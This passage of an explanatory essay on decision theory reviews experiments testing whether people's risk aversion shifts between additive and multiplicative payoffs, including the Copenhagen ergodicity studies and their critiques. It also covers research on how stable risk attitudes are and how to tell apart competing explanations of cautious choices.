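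### When payoffs add and when they multiply

Growth theory makes the more precise prediction that people's coefficient of relative risk aversion should be 0 (linear utility) when payoffs add and 1 (logarithmic utility) when they multiply.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Copenhagen with 18 participants, who made their choices in a brain scanner on two separate days. They started each day with 1,000 kroner (about $155) and spent roughly an hour watching abstract images appear one at a time and change their wealth. On one day each of nine images added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other each multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to two. Nobody told them that the two days would differ.

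They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles. Each gamble gave an even chance of getting either of two images. Participants did not see the results as they went along. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random, applied them to the participant's wealth, and paid out up to 2,000 kroner.

All 18 participants were more cautious on the day when payoffs multiplied. The most likely values of the fitted risk-aversion coefficient were 0.15 when payoffs added and 1.15 when they multiplied, and the average change was 1.00. A model with the coefficients fixed around 0 and 1 explained most participants' choices better than a single utility curve or a version of prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more than gains.

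A simpler analysis gives growth theory weaker support. Agents with linear and logarithmic utility would choose differently in only 25 of the 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants took the gamble that logarithmic utility favors in 72% of these choices, as the theory predicts. On the additive day, they should have mostly rejected it, but they took it 49% of the time. Meder and colleagues claim only that some people can behave as the theory predicts under certain laboratory conditions.

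The training also had a flaw. To keep wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner, the experimenters discarded many sequences of images. They discarded more sequences with high peaks on the multiplicative day and more with deep falls on the additive day, so participants could have formed too pessimistic a view of compounding.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that removed these limits, with its design and main analyses preregistered. The researchers recruited 68 people in Copenhagen, none with training in finance, mathematics or similar subjects, and analysed the choices of 58. In each of two sessions, participants saw 135 image changes and then made 160 choices. Their points were always on the screen and changed after every choice. They were paid cash in proportion to their final points, with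 an average of about $75 and a possible maximum of $730.

Linear and logarithmic utility can favor different gambles in the multiplicative session. In one possible choice, the first gamble multiplies points by 2.164 or 0.427, and the second by 1.184 or 1.006. Linear utility favors the first because its average factor is higher, 1.30 against 1.10. Logarithmic utility favors the second because one good and one bad result together multiply points by 1.19, against 0.92 with the first.

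The group's estimated risk-aversion coefficient was 0.10 when payoffs were additive and 1.06 when they were multiplicative. The second estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 0.66 to 1.46. All 58 participants had a higher coefficient in the multiplicative session. The statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, which makes people look more alike than they are, but the shift in the group's coefficient is large.

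Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, offered 81 economics students in Brussels 70 pairs of gambles. Payoffs were additive in half the pairs and multiplicative in the other half. The two gambles in each pair had the same mean but different spreads, so growth theory favors the safer one only when payoffs are multiplicative.

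Some of the students saw a clock counting up beside each pair of gambles. They chose the safer gamble significantly more often than the other students when payoffs were multiplicative, but about as often when payoffs were additive. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that intuitive decisions are closer to those that maximise growth, and that the students without a clock may have relied more on the expected values they had learned about in class.

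This is modest evidence for growth theory. The test compares hurried with unhurried students within each setting, because the experimenters thought risk was too hard to compare between settings. It therefore doesn't show that anyone became more cautious when payoffs multiplied. The students also gambled with imaginary money, and only the six with the highest final totals out of 81 won prizes, which gave those who wanted to win good reason to take the wider gamble.

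In *Rational Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2017), Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey let people bet real money repeatedly on a coin that they knew had a 60% chance of landing heads. Skjold and colleagues note that the average bet was about 15% of wealth, fairly close to the Kelly fraction of 20%. But individual bets varied widely, and 28% of the players went bust. The payoffs always compounded, so the experiment didn't test whether people bet differently when payoffs add.

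### Other explanations of the Copenhagen results

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the first Copenhagen experiment. They objected that the analysis treated every round as if it were the only one, although participants received only a final payment. They argued that expected utility theory should be applied to that payment.

An agent with one fixed utility curve can appear to have two, depending on whether later rounds add to its points or multiply them. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility for its final points, has 1,000 points now, and expects to gain another 9,000 in later rounds. For this agent, an even bet to win or lose 300 is only as bad as losing 4.5 points for certain. An observer who considered only the present 1,000 points would expect that figure to be about ten times as large for a logarithmic agent, and so would fit a risk-aversion coefficient of about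 0.1. If the later rounds instead multiply the agent's points by ten, the bet is as bad as losing 46 points now, and the observer would fit a coefficient of 1. Skjold and colleagues found almost exactly these two coefficients.

But this explanation also predicts that the difference will shrink as the session goes on. Once the agent has 5,500 points and expects 4,500 more, its apparent coefficient with additive payoffs rises to 0.55, and by the last round it reaches 1. Skjold and colleagues analysed the two halves of each session separately and found the same shift in both. A fixed logarithmic curve for final points is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for the second experiment.

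Doctor and colleagues also object that compounding is harder to work out, so people may avoid the wider gamble because they can't tell what their choices will lead to. Participants in the second experiment were about equally good at picking the better of two images in both sessions, so they had probably learned the images equally well. But the test doesn't measure how well they could predict the combined effect of a long run of results, which is harder than ranking two images.

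Doctor and colleagues also point out that people may give the two sides of a fair coin unequal weights, as Buchak's agents do, and that the analysis of the first experiment didn't account for this. But a person who underweights the better result should look cautious in both sessions, so unequal weights don't explain why people showed almost no caution in the session with additive payoffs.

A shortcut could have produced the whole pattern. The second experiment used 126 different pairs of gambles in each session. In every pair, one gamble combined the best and worst of four images, and the other combined the middle two. If a participant numbers the nine images from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best and picks the gamble with the higher total, the totals are equal in 34 of the pairs. In the other 92, she always picks the gamble with the higher expected utility, calculated with linear utility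 in the additive session and logarithmic utility in the multiplicative session.

This happens because the steps between neighboring images are fairly even in points in the first case and proportionally in the second. She would look like someone who maximises growth, yet she needs to know only the order of the images, not how results combine. Skjold and colleagues tested for some other shortcuts, such as sticking with the same side of the screen or with high-variance gambles after a reward, and found that they could not explain the results. Images with very uneven steps would help separate the shortcut from a real sensitivity to growth.

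The experiments show that the same person can look nearly risk-neutral and then clearly risk-averse within hours. This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a single fixed utility curve for points in the game. It is weaker evidence that people want growth or understand how to get it. Neither experiment let anyone lose their own money. Oliver Hulme, a neuroscientist, worked on both, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

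### How stable risk attitudes are

Differences between people persisted when the setting changed. In the second Copenhagen experiment, people who were more cautious when payoffs added also tended to be more cautious when payoffs multiplied, with a correlation of 0.44. Ford and Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), argue that psychology is fundamental to any general theory of decisions under uncertainty. The correlation gives this view some support, because growth theory alone predicts that everyone in the same setting will choose alike.

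Participants also filled in two standard questionnaires about everyday risk-taking. Neither their answers nor their age, sex or income helped predict their fitted coefficients. The only useful predictor of a person's caution in one session was their caution in the other.

Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017). These included questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking, and games with real money. Results from the games agreed only weakly with what people said about themselves. But the self-reports had a common factor, which also predicted some risky activities and was highly stable among 109 people retested after six months.

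Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues (2025) combined data on 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running surveys in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures*. People's reports of their willingness to take risks and of their risky habits were more stable over time than their behavior in games, though stability varied with age and the kind of risk. Agreement between measures was low, and the researchers question whether they capture the same thing.

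A person who describes herself as cautious will probably say the same in a few years, but we can't safely infer from this how she will choose in a laboratory gamble. Part of the reason may be that a few minutes of choices in a game are a noisy measure. "Risk attitude" may also cover several different traits, such as worry about losses, dislike of not knowing and a taste for excitement.

We can't tell whether caution is a preference in its own right or a means to other ends just from whether it stays the same over time. A farmer with no savings may be cautious for thirty years because he remains poor, and he would take more risks if he had money in the bank. Caution that seems to change may still be a preference in its own right, since tastes can change, and a poor test will give different results even for someone whose taste has not changed.

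### Choices that fit several explanations

Risk aversion poses a severe case of what economists call an identification problem, in which the same data fit several explanations. A person who refuses a bet may value each further gain less than the last, give extra weight to worse outcomes, need to avoid a loss that the experimenter doesn't know about, or have made a mistake.

Curved utility and a risk function can produce exactly the same choices over a whole class of gambles. For example, one agent might have square-root utility, while another has linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p². Each is offered a prize of x units with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The first agent values the gamble at (p√x)² and the second at p² × x, which is the same number. The two agents will therefore always choose alike among gambles of this kind, whatever the prizes and odds.

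An experimenter can separate a curved utility from a risk function by raising every payoff by the same amount. For example, adding one unit to both results of a coin toss for 0 or 2 units gives a toss for 1 or 3 units, 2 on average. The agent with square-root utility values the new toss at about 1.87 units, while the agent with a risk function values it at 1.5. The Allais lotteries can also help, provided that regret doesn't change the outcomes.

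A hidden constraint, such as the wealth floor in the model of Zhang and colleagues, needs a different test, in which the constraint changes and the gamble stays the same. An experimenter could promise to cover losses that would stop someone from playing on, or offer the bet just before and just after payday. If people's caution disappears when the constraint is relaxed, it was probably a response to the constraint. The promise must leave the gamble's odds and prizes unchanged, or it would make the gamble more attractive to everyone.

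A growth maximiser cannot be identified from choices made under only one rule for how wealth changes. If payoffs always multiply wealth, for example, it makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility. Its apparent utility function changes only when the rule does, which is why both Copenhagen experiments tested each person in two settings. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) describes a computer experiment that tests whether an observer could pick out a growth maximiser in a reasonable time from simulated agents that each have a different fixed utility function. The rules in the experiment range from additive to multiplicative.

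Mistakes can look like caution when most of the risky options are good. Someone who always prefers the risky option but answers at random a fifth of the time will take the safe option in 10% of her choices, and a fitted curve may show her as slightly risk-averse. Asking the same question twice reveals this kind of inconsistency, but not a mistake people make every time, such as overlooking how bets combine. To detect that kind of mistake, the experimenter has to show people the combined results and ask whether they want to change their answer.

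Experimenters can also look for mistakes by making points count as chances of winning a single prize, as in the stag hunt experiment. Someone who still accepts fewer points on average in exchange for a smaller spread may have misunderstood how the points work, or may care about points for their own sake.

Finding that someone has concave utility or a convex risk function doesn't show whether she values safety for its own sake, since either may reflect her circumstances. A better test would be a single choice between one cup of coffee, to be drunk at once, and a coin toss for two cups or none, with every possible result clearly displayed. If someone who enjoys a second cup as much as the first still chose the sure cup, and stood by that choice when asked again, a taste for safety would explain her choice much better than it explains most choices recorded in laboratories.
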